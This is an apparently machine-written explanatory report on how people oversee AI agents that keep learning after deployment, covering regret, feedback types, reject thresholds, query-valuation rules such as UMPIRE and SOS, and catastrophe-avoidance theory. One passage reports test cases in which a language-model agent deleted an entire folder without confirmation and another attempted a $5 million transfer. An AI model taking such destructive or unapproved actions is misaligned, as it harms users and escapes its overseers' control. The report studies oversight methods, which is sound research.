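# Human oversight of online learning agents under uncertainty and risk

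## How an online learning agent works and where people can step in

Human oversight of online learning agents is the supervision of automated systems that keep learning after deployment. An online learning agent acts, receives feedback and updates its behaviour, repeating this cycle for as long as it runs. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists uses ranging from choosing news articles, adverts and prices to controlling robots. As early as 1933, William Thompson proposed that doctors running a medical trial should use the results so far, however few, when choosing the next patient's treatment.

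A person can test and approve a fixed system once, but an agent that keeps learning soon differs from the version that was approved. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as supervision by at least one natural person, typically someone with the authority to influence the system's operations or effects. This report calls that person the supervisor, though some papers say mentor, expert or oracle. The agent can ask the supervisor, and the supervisor can take over from the agent or approve what it does or learns. Researchers disagree mostly about when the supervisor should act, and the options depend on how the agent learns.

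### The learning loop

Most machine learning works in batches. Developers collect data, fit a model and release it, and the model learns nothing new after that. Online learning joins these steps into a cycle, which Seldin (2025) calls "Act - Observe - Analyze" in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*.

A shop might use a software agent that decides on refund requests and learns from complaints. When a customer asks for $40 back for a kettle that never worked, the agent uses the price, the stated reason and the customer's purchase history to choose an action, either approving or refusing the request. The customer may complain about a refusal, and staff may uphold the complaint, but an approval usually brings no feedback. After an upheld complaint, the agent updates by raising its estimate that requests of this kind are genuine, which makes it slightly more likely to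 approve the next request for a broken kettle.

Even this small loop has a fault. Complaints follow refusals and almost never follow approvals, since people don't complain about receiving money they were not owed. Every upheld complaint therefore pushes the agent towards approving more, and no feedback pushes it towards refusing more. Left alone, it would drift towards paying nearly everyone while its complaint rate kept falling. A test before launch would not have found the problem, because the agent behaved well at launch.

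Acting on the agent's output can also change the cases that arrive later. In Seldin's example, a program predicts congestion on a network link, and its predictions stop being true once operators use them to reroute traffic. A refund agent that readily grants refunds for one stated reason will probably see that reason more often. The usual statistical guarantees for batch learning don't apply here because they assume that new cases resemble the training data.

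### Exploration and regret

An agent gets data only from the actions it tries, so, as Slivkins points out, one that always picks the same option cannot learn whether another is better. It therefore has to both explore, by trying actions whose results are still uncertain, and exploit, by taking the action that its data so far favour. Too little exploration can leave it stuck with a mediocre choice, while too much wastes cases on choices that already look poor. The refund agent explores on real customers, by approving some requests it would otherwise refuse or refusing some it would otherwise approve. A supervisor who sees one odd decision cannot tell from that decision alone whether the agent erred or was exploring.

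Researchers usually score a learning agent by its regret, which is the gap between what a stated benchmark policy would have achieved and what the agent achieved on the same cases while learning. In the simplest version, the benchmark is the best single action in hindsight. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines regret as OPT − ALG, where OPT is the total that this action would have earned over all rounds and ALG is the total that the agent earned. If the benchmark would have saved the shop $9,000 over 1,000 requests and the agent saved $8,600, the agent's regret is $400, or 40 cents a request.

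The usual aim is vanishing regret, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, a hundred times as many rounds bring ten times the total regret, and the average falls to a tenth.

Regret has two limitations that matter for oversight. First, it compares the agent with the best rule in a limited set, so an agent can have low regret and still be bad if every rule in the set is bad. "Always approve" is a weak standard for refunds, for example. When cases differ, it is better to compare the agent with the best policy that chooses an action based on the details of each case. Second, regret is a total, so the $400 could come from forty $10 mistakes or one large one.

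### What the agent gets to see

How fast an agent can learn depends on how much each round reveals. Under full feedback, it sees the result every possible action would have had. Seldin gives the stock market as the standard case, where an investor sees the next day's prices for all stocks, including those they didn't buy, and can work out how any other portfolio would have done. The refund agent would have full feedback if an auditor later established the truth about every request.

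With bandit feedback, the learner sees the result of only the action it took. A doctor, for example, sees how a patient did on the treatment given but not how the same patient would have done on another. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown payoffs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* explains that this restriction forces a trade-off between exploring and exploiting, because the learner cannot directly assess an action it has not played. In some problems, the learner also learns something about actions it did not take. A shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the buyer would also have paid less.

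With selective feedback, an agent learns the outcomes of only some of its decisions. In the textbook example, used in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. This differs from bandit feedback because making the loan also reveals what refusing would have been worth, while refusing reveals nothing. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) gives the older name for this pattern, "apple tasting".

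*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies the most important version for human oversight, in which the learner sees the right answer only when it declines to decide and passes the case on. Its examples are a smart speaker that sends hard requests to a larger model, a diagnostic system that recommends further tests, and a security system that calls for human review instead of deciding whether to raise an alarm. Earlier work by Cortes and colleagues assumed the opposite, that feedback comes only when the learner does decide. Either assumption can be right, depending on whether the learner gets an answer back after handing over a case. If it gets answers only that way, getting no feedback after deciding alone doesn't indicate whether it was right, and a learner that is confidently wrong is not corrected.

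### Two kinds of uncertainty and two kinds of error

An agent's uncertainty can be epistemic, which more data would reduce, or aleatoric, which remains however much data the agent gathers. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds both on the coin landing heads or tails and on the word meaning head or tail. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of reading would tell them how the coin will land. A single probability does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

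The refund agent faces both kinds of uncertainty. Among customers with the same purchase history and the same complaint, some are honest and some are not, and the agent cannot tell which from the record, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. The uncertainty is epistemic when a request concerns a product line the shop launched yesterday, because the request is an unfamiliar input, a case unlike those the agent has learned from. If the agent asks a supervisor about the new product, it learns something it can use in later cases. Asking about the customers with identical records may help the agent decide the present case correctly, if the supervisor can telephone and find out more, but it does little for the next one.

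The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the agent can observe, so "irreducible" uncertainty may become reducible when the agent can observe more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that two groups that overlap on the available details may separate once the agent receives one more detail. For refunds, a required photograph of the kettle might be that detail. *Machine Learning* (2025) finds that most of the literature, with exceptions, ties aleatoric uncertainty to randomness and epistemic uncertainty to the state of knowledge.

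*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction, between ambiguous and novel cases, for systems that may decline to answer. "Ambiguous" here only partly matches "aleatoric", because it includes cases where the chosen type of model is too simple for the pattern in the data. A better model would help in those cases, but more examples would not, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman count that uncertainty as epistemic.

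Errors also differ in whether anyone can correct them. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, staff can pay it next week and apologise. An irreversible error is one whose harm cannot be repaired by later good performance, such as a fatal dose from an agent that adjusts medication. Regret allows gains in one round to offset losses in another, which is suitable for refunds, but irreversible errors need a separate theory.

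### The one-round rule for asking

When should the agent hand a case to a person? Such a request, for the right action in the present case, is a query. Consider one case by itself and suppose that the supervisor always answers correctly. If the agent acts, its expected loss is the probability of error times the cost of an error. If it asks, the loss is the cost of the query. So it should ask when

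probability of error × cost of error > cost of asking.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 100 and asking a person carries a penalty of 5. At a 3% chance of error, acting carries an average penalty of 3, so the agent should act. At a 12% chance, the average penalty for acting rises to 12, so the agent should ask. The penalties for acting and asking are equal at 5/100, so the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 5%.

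The credit belongs to C. K. Chow, who published on machine recognition of characters in 1957. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the optimal rule for rejecting a case and derived a general relation between error and rejection rates. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule as a threshold whose best value depends on the relative costs of errors and rejections. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form, in which an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the agent rejects a case when the probability of the most likely answer is at most 1 − c. In the example, c is 0.05, so the agent acts only when it is more than 95% sure.

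When the agent chooses between two answers, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so if an error costs 100, a query that costs 50 or more is never worth making. If the supervisor errs in 2% of cases, asking costs 5 plus an expected 2, and the threshold rises from 5% to 7%. Errors can also have unequal costs. Suppose the supervisor is always right, but a wrongly approved refund costs 100 and a wrongly refused one costs 20. The agent should then approve when the chance of fraud is below 5%, refuse when it is above 75%, and ask in between.

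Chow's rule is incomplete for an agent that learns. It considers only how a query helps with the present case, although the answer also improves later decisions. It also treats the probability of error as known, when the agent is still estimating it from limited experience. The rule is optimal for true probabilities, but Hendrickx and colleagues call it inappropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates from data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that tested its method on remote-sensing images, reaches the same conclusion and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. An online learner's estimates also change with every update, so a threshold that fits this week's estimates may not fit next week's.

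Selective feedback can make such a mistake permanent. Suppose the agent puts its chance of error on some kind of request at 4% when the truth is 12%. It acts every time, with an expected loss of 12, compared with 5 for a query. Because it never asks, it never gets the answers that would correct its estimate. Gangrade and colleagues address this by having the learner ask at random. Their learner keeps every candidate rule that no answer has contradicted. It follows these rules when they agree and asks with probability p when they disagree. Each answer eliminates the rules that would have got the case wrong. A bad rule survives for on the order of 1/p mistakes, so bad rules last longer when the learner asks less often.

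### Four places to step in

Sterz and colleagues mention that a supervisor can, among other things, intervene while a system runs, reverse faulty decisions and adjust parameters. With an agent that learns, a supervisor can act at one or more of four points in each turn of the loop: before an action, during a run, on the feedback, and on the update.

Before the agent acts, the supervisor can answer its questions. Supporters of letting the agent ask argue that most cases are routine and that human attention should go to those where the agent is unsure.

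During a run, a person can watch the agent's decisions and replace one of them (an override) or take control for a period (a takeover). Supporters of watching argue that people may notice errors the agent does not flag. Others prefer to rely on risk limits, which are bounds on harm or loss that people set in advance. The shop might cap refunds at $5,000 a day and, once the agent reaches the cap, switch to a fallback, a simple procedure agreed beforehand, such as sending every request to staff. Supporters of limits would rather decide on the response calmly in advance than depend on someone reacting in time.

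People can also use feedback screening, which means checking, filtering or reweighting feedback before the agent learns from it, for instance by removing complaints filed by a ring of fraudsters. Its supporters reason that a learner's bad behaviour often starts with bad data, so people should try to prevent it by correcting the data first.

People can step in at the update by testing a changed version of the agent before it replaces the one in use. Advocates of update approval treat each changed version as a new product that needs its own test. Testing every new version on the same set of known fraudulent requests would have exposed the refund agent's drift towards paying everyone.

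These positions give the supervisor different powers and views of the situation. Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone answering a query can study one customer's whole record but decides only that request. Someone approving an update can block a change that would affect thousands of customers, but must rely on test results alone. Someone watching a quiet queue can step in at any moment, but only if they are still paying attention.

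## The case for letting the agent ask: what a question is worth

Supporters of letting the agent ask argue that human attention is scarce, and that a person who reviews every case spends most of the day confirming decisions that were already right. They also argue that the agent is best placed to find the cases it cannot decide well alone, because it handles every case and estimates its own chance of error. The argument is strongest where errors are harmful but can be corrected, such as a wrongly refused refund, because an agent that chooses when to ask will sometimes act alone when it should have asked.

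Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this view into a rule: the agent should ask only when the expected improvement in the outcome justifies the user's time and effort. The value of a question is

expected worth of the best decision after the answer − expected worth of the best decision now.

The agent asks when this value exceeds the cost of asking. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same test to systems that pay experts for answers, where a query helps if it is expected to reduce loss by more than the expert's fee.

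Suppose the refund agent puts the chance that a claim is genuine at 60%. A right decision earns 10 points and a wrong one earns none, so approving now earns 6 points on average. The agent could instead ask a member of staff whether the customer's photograph shows a fault. There is a 60% chance that it does, which would raise the chance of a genuine claim to 90%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 15% and the agent should refuse. With the answer, the agent decides correctly 88% of the time and earns 8.8 points on average. The question is therefore worth 8.8 − 6 = 2.8 points, and the agent should ask if asking loses it 1 point.

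If a right decision were worth only 1 point, the same question would be worth 0.28 and the agent should not ask, even though it is just as unsure. A question is also worth nothing if the agent would approve the claim whatever the answer. For these reasons, Dong and colleagues object to agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. They tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using the language models GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed guessing animals (worth 1 point) with diagnosing diseases (worth 10), it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

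*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent continues working. When several agents share one person, the best choice also depends on which agents' questions are already waiting.

Like Chow's rule, these calculations leave out what an answer is worth in later cases.

### A mediator with three choices

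*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023; presented at NeurIPS 2022) studies an agent, called a mediator, that works between a fallible person and an expert. In the main example, an apprentice clinician classes each patient as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. The mediator can accept the apprentice's diagnosis, intervene with its own, or request one from a senior doctor. In this report's terms, the senior doctor is the supervisor and the request is a query.

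The mediator learns the right diagnosis only when it makes a request. If it accepts or intervenes, it gets no feedback, not even on whether the patient received the wrong diagnosis.

If a wrong diagnosis costs 1, the expected costs for the present patient are:

- **Accept:** 1 − the probability the model gives to the apprentice's diagnosis.
- **Intervene:** 1 − the probability the model gives to its own best diagnosis + the cost of intervening.
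- **Request:** the cost of a request.

Intervening has an added cost for the trouble of making the apprentice reconsider. Suppose this added cost is 0.1 and a request costs 0.3. If the model assigns a probability of 0.15 to the apprentice's diagnosis and 0.75 to its own best diagnosis, the expected costs are 0.85 for accepting, 0.35 for intervening and 0.30 for requesting, so the mediator requests. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.85, the expected costs are 0.90, 0.25 and 0.30, so the mediator intervenes.

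With these penalties, a mediator that disagrees with the apprentice asks whenever its confidence in its own diagnosis is below 80%. If it agrees, it asks only when its confidence is below 70%, because accepting the apprentice's diagnosis carries no penalty. With no apprentice and no penalty for intervening, the calculation reduces to Chow's rule.

### How a confident mistake lasts

Jarrett and colleagues call this rule greedy because it minimises only the cost of the present case. It is the best rule for a model that is already perfect or cannot learn, but it can preserve the mistakes of a model that is still learning.

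Suppose the apprentice in the second example was right that the patient is at risk of dementia, and the model was wrong to put 85% probability on "normal". The mediator replaces a right diagnosis with a wrong one, receives no feedback, and will do the same with the next similar patient. If the model had put only 75% on "normal", the mediator would have asked and learned the right answer. The greedy rule therefore corrects the model's mistakes only when the model's confidence is low enough for the mediator to ask.

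The mediator does explore to some extent. Early on, the model spreads its probabilities widely, so the mediator asks often and learns from the answers. It stops exploring once the model becomes confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.

The same problem occurs in lending. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) shows that a lending model can collect too little data on the people it wrongly rejects and, even with continual feedback, "never ends up correcting itself". A bank at least discovers its wrong approvals when those borrowers default, whereas the mediator discovers neither its wrong acceptances nor its wrong interventions.

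Exploration is the usual remedy for a learner that settles too early, but the standard methods assume that every action brings some feedback. One common method, epsilon-greedy, chooses at random in a small share of rounds. If the mediator chooses at random among its three options in 10% of rounds, it makes a random request in only about 3 rounds in 100. In nearly 7 in 100, it accepts or intervenes at random, which risks a wrong diagnosis and gives it no feedback.

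Methods based on optimism do even worse. They favour options that might turn out better than they look, which makes sense when trying an option reveals its quality. Here, the mediator learns only from requests, and optimism leads it to make fewer of them because its own uncertain diagnoses look more attractive.

### Making informative questions cheaper

A simple repair is to follow the greedy rule but make a request in some fixed share of cases chosen at random. This always brings an answer, but it spends as much on patients the model already understands as on those it does not. UMPIRE, the algorithm that Jarrett and colleagues propose, instead lowers the price of a request when the answer is likely to improve the model:

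discounted price = (1 − expected learning) × ordinary price.

The learning term runs from 0 to 1. UMPIRE estimates it by drawing many versions of the model that are plausible given the answers so far and measuring how much they disagree. This disagreement is the mutual information between the model's parameters and the expert's answer, computed as the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions.

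Suppose an agent must choose between two diagnoses and has two plausible versions of its model. If both versions give even odds, their average is also even odds, and the mutual information between the answer and the model version is zero. The uncertainty is aleatoric, and an answer would teach the model nothing general. If one version gives 95% to the first diagnosis and the other gives 95% to the second, the average is still even odds, but the versions strongly disagree. This uncertainty is epistemic, and the mutual information is about 71% of its maximum because the answer would be strong evidence about which version is right.

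A discount on requests can free the mediator from the trap. When the model assigned 85% probability to its own diagnosis, intervening cost 0.25 and requesting cost 0.30. If the plausible versions of the model disagree enough to lower the cost of a request by a third, to 0.20, UMPIRE makes the request because it now costs less than intervening. As the model learns, the versions converge, the discount shrinks, and UMPIRE approaches the greedy rule.

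The discount is a rough measure of what an answer is worth. Jarrett and colleagues prove that mutual information sets an upper limit on the expected improvement in the model, and the real improvement may be much smaller. The formula also does not account for how many cases remain, although an answer that helps with ten thousand future patients is worth more than one that helps with ten.

Jarrett and colleagues tested UMPIRE on six tasks. Two used patient records, for Alzheimer's disease and for lung disease in people with cystic fibrosis. The other four were recognising hand postures from glove data, picking out signals in telescope data, playing a moon-landing game and solving a synthetic problem. They ran each task ten times, for 2,000 rounds per run (500 for the synthetic problem). The "apprentice" was simulated, with a 50% chance of random error on each case, and the mediator started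 with one example of each possible answer.

The experiments compared UMPIRE with leaving the apprentice alone and with ten other methods, including the greedy rule, epsilon-greedy, random requests and versions of Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible model at random and acts as if it were true. UMPIRE had the lowest regret on all six tasks. The most informative comparison is with a method that made requests at random but, by design, as often as UMPIRE did at each stage. On the Alzheimer's data, the random method accepted 128 wrong diagnoses, against 90 for UMPIRE. It intervened when it should not have in 211 cases, against 130, and failed to ask in 175 cases where both the apprentice and the model were wrong, against 125. Since both methods asked equally often, UMPIRE's advantage came from better choices of which patients to ask about.

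The advantage grew when requests carried a higher penalty and shrank when the expert's answers were noisy, because noise made the estimates of uncertainty less useful. Jarrett and colleagues also warn that an agent learning from scratch may perform poorly at first, and that real clinicians may not follow its recommendations. Their experiments support the method of choosing questions, but they do not measure how well it would work in a real clinic.

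### Checking cases that look safe

UMPIRE can still miss a mistake that all its plausible versions share. Because those versions agree, the expected learning is near zero and the request gets no discount. Jarrett and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small chance of making a request regardless of the estimates.

Random checks of this kind come from research on apple tasting, in which a learner can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses them for a learner with an unreliable guide that is easy to consult and an expert who is harder to consult. When a classifier predicts that the two would disagree, the learner consults the expert and finds out whether the prediction was right. When the classifier predicts agreement, the learner normally follows the guide, which would leave wrong predictions undiscovered, so it also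 consults the expert in some of these cases, chosen at random. The learner runs separate checks for each action the guide can suggest, because some actions are much more common than others. A shop could do the same for each kind of refund request, so that requests about broken kettles don't take up the checks needed for rarer products.

Randomness is not always necessary. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a learner can succeed with a fixed procedure even if it sees the right label only after one of its two possible predictions. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) traces another fixed procedure to work from 1994. This procedure resembles the learner of Gangrade and colleagues but asks whenever the surviving rules disagree. It avoids the trap as long as one of the candidate rules is correct. If none is, they may all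 agree on a wrong answer. A random check can still find that error because it selects cases independently of what the agent has learned.

The drawback is that the agent asks many routine questions. An agent that checks 5% of the cases it would otherwise decide alone sends 50 queries for every 1,000 such cases, and most of the answers will confirm what it was going to do. Even the useful answers may come late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that in a busy service the agent learns nothing until an expert reaches the case.

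### Setting a limit on missed help

All the rules so far need a number for how undesirable a query is relative to an error. Many organisations would struggle to give one, but could say what share of useful questions they would accept missing. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They define "support" as any outside help, from a person or from a tool such as a database. Among the cases in which support would have materially improved the agent's output, the missed-support error is the share in which the agent acted alone. Their method aims to ask as seldom as possible while keeping this share below a chosen limit.

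If the agent knew the chance that support would help in each case, the best policy would be to ask whenever that chance was above some threshold. Every query counts the same towards the total, so the agent should use its queries where they are most likely to help. Suppose support has an 80% chance of helping in 100 refund cases, a 10% chance in another 200, and no chance in the remaining 700. It would help in about 100 cases. To miss no more than 10% of them, the agent should ask about all of the first group, which catches 80, and half of the second, which catches 10 more. That takes 200 queries, while an agent asking at random would need 900 to catch as many.

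Kiyani and colleagues stress that this chance depends on the supervisor as well as the agent. The agent may be very unsure about a case that no supervisor could settle, so asking would waste the supervisor's time. It may also be fairly sure about a case where the supervisor has decisive information, such as a warehouse record the agent cannot see.

In practice, the agent does not know these chances, and it finds out whether support would have helped only when it asks. The algorithm that Kiyani and colleagues propose, Strategic Oversight for Support-seeking (SOS), therefore combines an estimated score with random checks:

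1. The agent drafts an answer, and SOS scores the case from 0 to 1 for how likely support is to help.
2. If the score reaches the current threshold, the agent asks. If not, it still asks with a small fixed probability, the check rate.
3. If it asked and support helped, SOS moves the threshold. If support did not help, the threshold stays where it is.

A useful query above the threshold raises it slightly, which makes the agent ask less. A random check that exposes a missed case lowers it by much more. Let the limit on missed support be 0.1, the check rate 0.05 and the step size, which controls how fast the threshold moves, 0.02. A useful query above the threshold raises it by

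0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

A check that exposes a missed case lowers it by

0.02 × (0.95 − 0.1) / 0.05 = 0.34.

The second change is so large because of the division by 0.05. If the agent checks one in twenty of the cases below the threshold, each useful case it finds there represents about twenty useful cases.

The increases and decreases in the threshold balance at the chosen limit. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases where support would help, 105 fall below the threshold. Random checks catch about 5 of these, which lowers the threshold by about 1.79 in total. The 895 cases above the threshold raise it by the same amount. The agent misses the remaining 100 cases, or 10%. If it missed more, the threshold would tend to fall until the balance returned.

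Kiyani and colleagues prove that the missed-support error stays below the limit plus a margin that shrinks as useful cases accumulate. The proof does not assume that future cases resemble past ones, which suits an agent whose behaviour keeps changing. It also holds if the scores are poor, although the agent then has to ask more often. But the margin shrinks slowly. With the settings above and 95% confidence, their formula gives an upper bound of more than 100% after 1,000 useful cases, which guarantees nothing, and just under 19% after 100,000. A higher check rate tightens the guarantee and steadies the threshold, but requires more queries.

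### Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

Kiyani and colleagues tested SOS with three language models on four tasks:

- **Medical diagnosis:** support revealed further history, examination findings and laboratory results.
- **Questions about tables:** support let the model query the database.
- **Planning household chores for a robot:** support revealed where objects were and what constraints applied in the home.
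- **Competition mathematics:** a stronger model gave hints without solving the whole problem.

Each model first decided for itself when to seek support. The table gives the results as percentages. For comparison, the last column shows the miss rate of an agent that asked equally often but at random, which is 100% minus its rate of asking.

| Task | Model | Support would help | Model asks | Useful support missed | Missed if asking at random |
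|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Qwen-2.5-7B | 11 | 23 | 71 | 77 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 47 | 53 | 53 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 20 | 54 | 28 | 46 |
| Tables | Qwen-2.5-7B | 24 | 76 | 11 | 24 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 46 | 43 | 54 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 17 | 30 | 63 | 70 |
| Household plans | Qwen-2.5-7B | 42 | 42 | 58 | 58 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51 | 63 | 34 | 37 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
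| Mathematics | Qwen-2.5-7B | 17 | 28 | 71 | 72 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 65 | 14 | 35 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 13 | 53 | 37 | 47 |

These results cast doubt on the claim that the agent is best placed to notice when it needs help. In three of the twelve pairings, the model's choices of when to ask beat random asking by less than a percentage point, if at all. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked for help on 65% of problems, although support would have helped on only 4%, and it still failed to ask on one in seven of the problems where support would have helped.

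Kiyani and colleagues then set the limit for SOS at each model's own rate of missed support and compared how often each approach asked. SOS settled near the limit in all twelve pairings. When its score was learned from a numerical summary of the request, it asked less often than the model alone in every pairing. A version that started from the model's stated confidence and learned corrections to it asked less often in eleven. Using the stated confidence without corrections gave unstable results and sometimes asked more often than the model alone. This weakness bears on whether an agent's own uncertainty can be trusted.

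So an agent that asks can be useful even if it is bad at judging when to ask, as long as a separate procedure learns from the answers. The comparison shows that SOS saves queries, but some of the limits were very loose. A hospital would not be satisfied with matching a model that misses 71% of useful support, and a stricter limit would take more queries.

The error measure also leaves out cases where support makes a right answer wrong. With extra medical evidence, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 37.4% to 36.9%, even though the evidence corrected a wrong diagnosis in 10.6% of cases, so it must have turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one in about 11%. SOS would count the corrections as reasons to ask and leave out the new errors. Outside a test, it may also be hard to tell whether support helped. Kiyani and colleagues suggest treating any changed answer as an improvement if the support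 is reliable, but with an unreliable supervisor this would reward the agent for asking even when the support misled it.

### Knowing what to ask

The three models in those experiments are well behind current ones, which might be expected to ask better questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models in November 2026 on a related skill, choosing the right question. They built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses, in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but made no difference. In one task, the first vehicle had to be back by 10:00, which changed the best plan, but a similar deadline for the second vehicle did not.

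The models' first plans were unworkable in 5% to 28% of tasks when they had all the facts, and in 58% to 98% when they had to ask for them. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the lookalike facts that did not. Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

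The test was strict in that the operator answered only questions about specific objects, so a model could not ask whether there was anything else it should know. The models also started each task afresh, so they could not learn over time which questions were useful, as an online learning agent might. Even with these limits, the result weakens the case for relying on the agent to choose its own questions, because it must already know a good deal about a problem to see which missing fact could change its decision.

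The answers can be incomplete too. The theory of online decision mediation assumes that each request returns the right action, but when 19 people played the operator, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An agent told only "no, that won't work" has to ask again to find out what its mistake was.

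## The case for letting the agent ask: errors that cannot be undone

The rules for asking described so far weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, and they let many small successes make up for an occasional failure. That makes no sense when a single failure cannot be undone. Suppose a hospital uses an online learning agent to choose between a low and a high dose of a drug, and a wrong dose can kill. If the agent is safe with probability 0.9999 in each round, its average record looks excellent. Over 10,000 rounds, however, its chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. To keep the total risk to 1%, the agent would need a risk of about one in a million per round.

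Vanishing regret does not solve the problem of errors that cannot be undone. An agent whose errors grow with the square root of the number of rounds still makes about 1,000 errors in a million rounds. That error rate would be fine for refunds, which can be corrected, but terrible for drug doses, where an error can kill a patient.

Exploration is also dangerous when errors cannot be undone. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an environment with two actions. One earns a reward of 1 in every round, while the other leads to a "trap", a state in which the agent never receives any reward, whatever it does. An agent that doesn't know which action is which can only guess, so no algorithm does well both in this environment and in the one with the actions swapped. Kosoy points out that many learning algorithms with general guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter,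 because they explore at random. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers agents that are certain to become optimal in the long run. It proves that, unless near-maximal rewards can last forever, such an agent must eventually either cause each conceivable event, including its own destruction, or lose the ability to cause that event.

If a doctor already knows that the high dose is dangerous for a certain patient, the agent can learn this by asking instead of trying the dose. Questions here replace experiments that nobody should run, whereas in the refund shop they saved money.

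The problem also affects software agents. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which an instruction began with archiving one file and ended with deleting everything in a documents folder. The language model Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking for confirmation. In another test, a model attempted a $5 million transfer that failed only because the account held too little money. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that agents usually work in many steps, so if an assumption at the second step goes unchecked, everything after it can depend on that assumption.

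### Multiplying the chances of safety

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) develop a theory of errors that cannot be undone. They call any irreparable harm a catastrophe, such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. In each round, the agent sees a case and either acts or asks the supervisor, who shows it what the supervisor would do.

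The payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's objective is the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. For example, payoffs of 0.99, 0.9 and 1 give 0.891. Because no payoff exceeds 1, later rounds cannot raise the product, whereas in a sum, good rounds can make up for a bad one.

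Regret is the supervisor's product minus the agent's product on the same cases. If the supervisor would have had a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent had 95%, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the planned number of rounds, T, increases. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent queries the supervisor to approach zero. Total regret can fall as the run gets longer because the agent knows T in advance and behaves more cautiously in each round of a longer run.

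The agent never observes its payoffs. If a patient recovers, nobody can tell from the recovery whether the dose carried a risk of one in ten or one in a million. The agent therefore learns only from the supervisor's answers, as the mediator in the dementia example did.

To apply an answer to a new case, the agent needs some link between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that what is safe in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. More exactly, suppose the agent copies the supervisor's action from an old case to a new one. The difference in safety between the copied action and the action the supervisor would take in the new case is at most

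L × the distance between the cases,

where L is a fixed number. Suppose the only relevant fact about a patient is kidney function, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is 1. If the doctor chose the low dose for a patient at 0.40, then giving the low dose to a patient at 0.41 is at most 0.01 less safe than whatever the doctor would choose.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalization is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which an agent queries its supervisor shrinks to zero, there are problems on which its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the supervisor would certainly avoid. This holds even if the agent knows L and sees the full list of cases in advance.

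The proof divides the range of cases into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of the two doses is perfectly safe. The other dose is most dangerous in the middle of the section and becomes harmless at the edges, so the safe dose can switch at each boundary without breaking local generalization. The agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the safe dose in another.

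Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections receive no query. The agent can only guess the dose for the patients in those sections, about 900,000 people, so it gives about 450,000 of them the wrong one. Each wrong dose carries an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

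The construction works only if the number of sections is much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than the number of rounds. With a million sections, each wrong dose would be so close to harmless that an agent that was wrong every time would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

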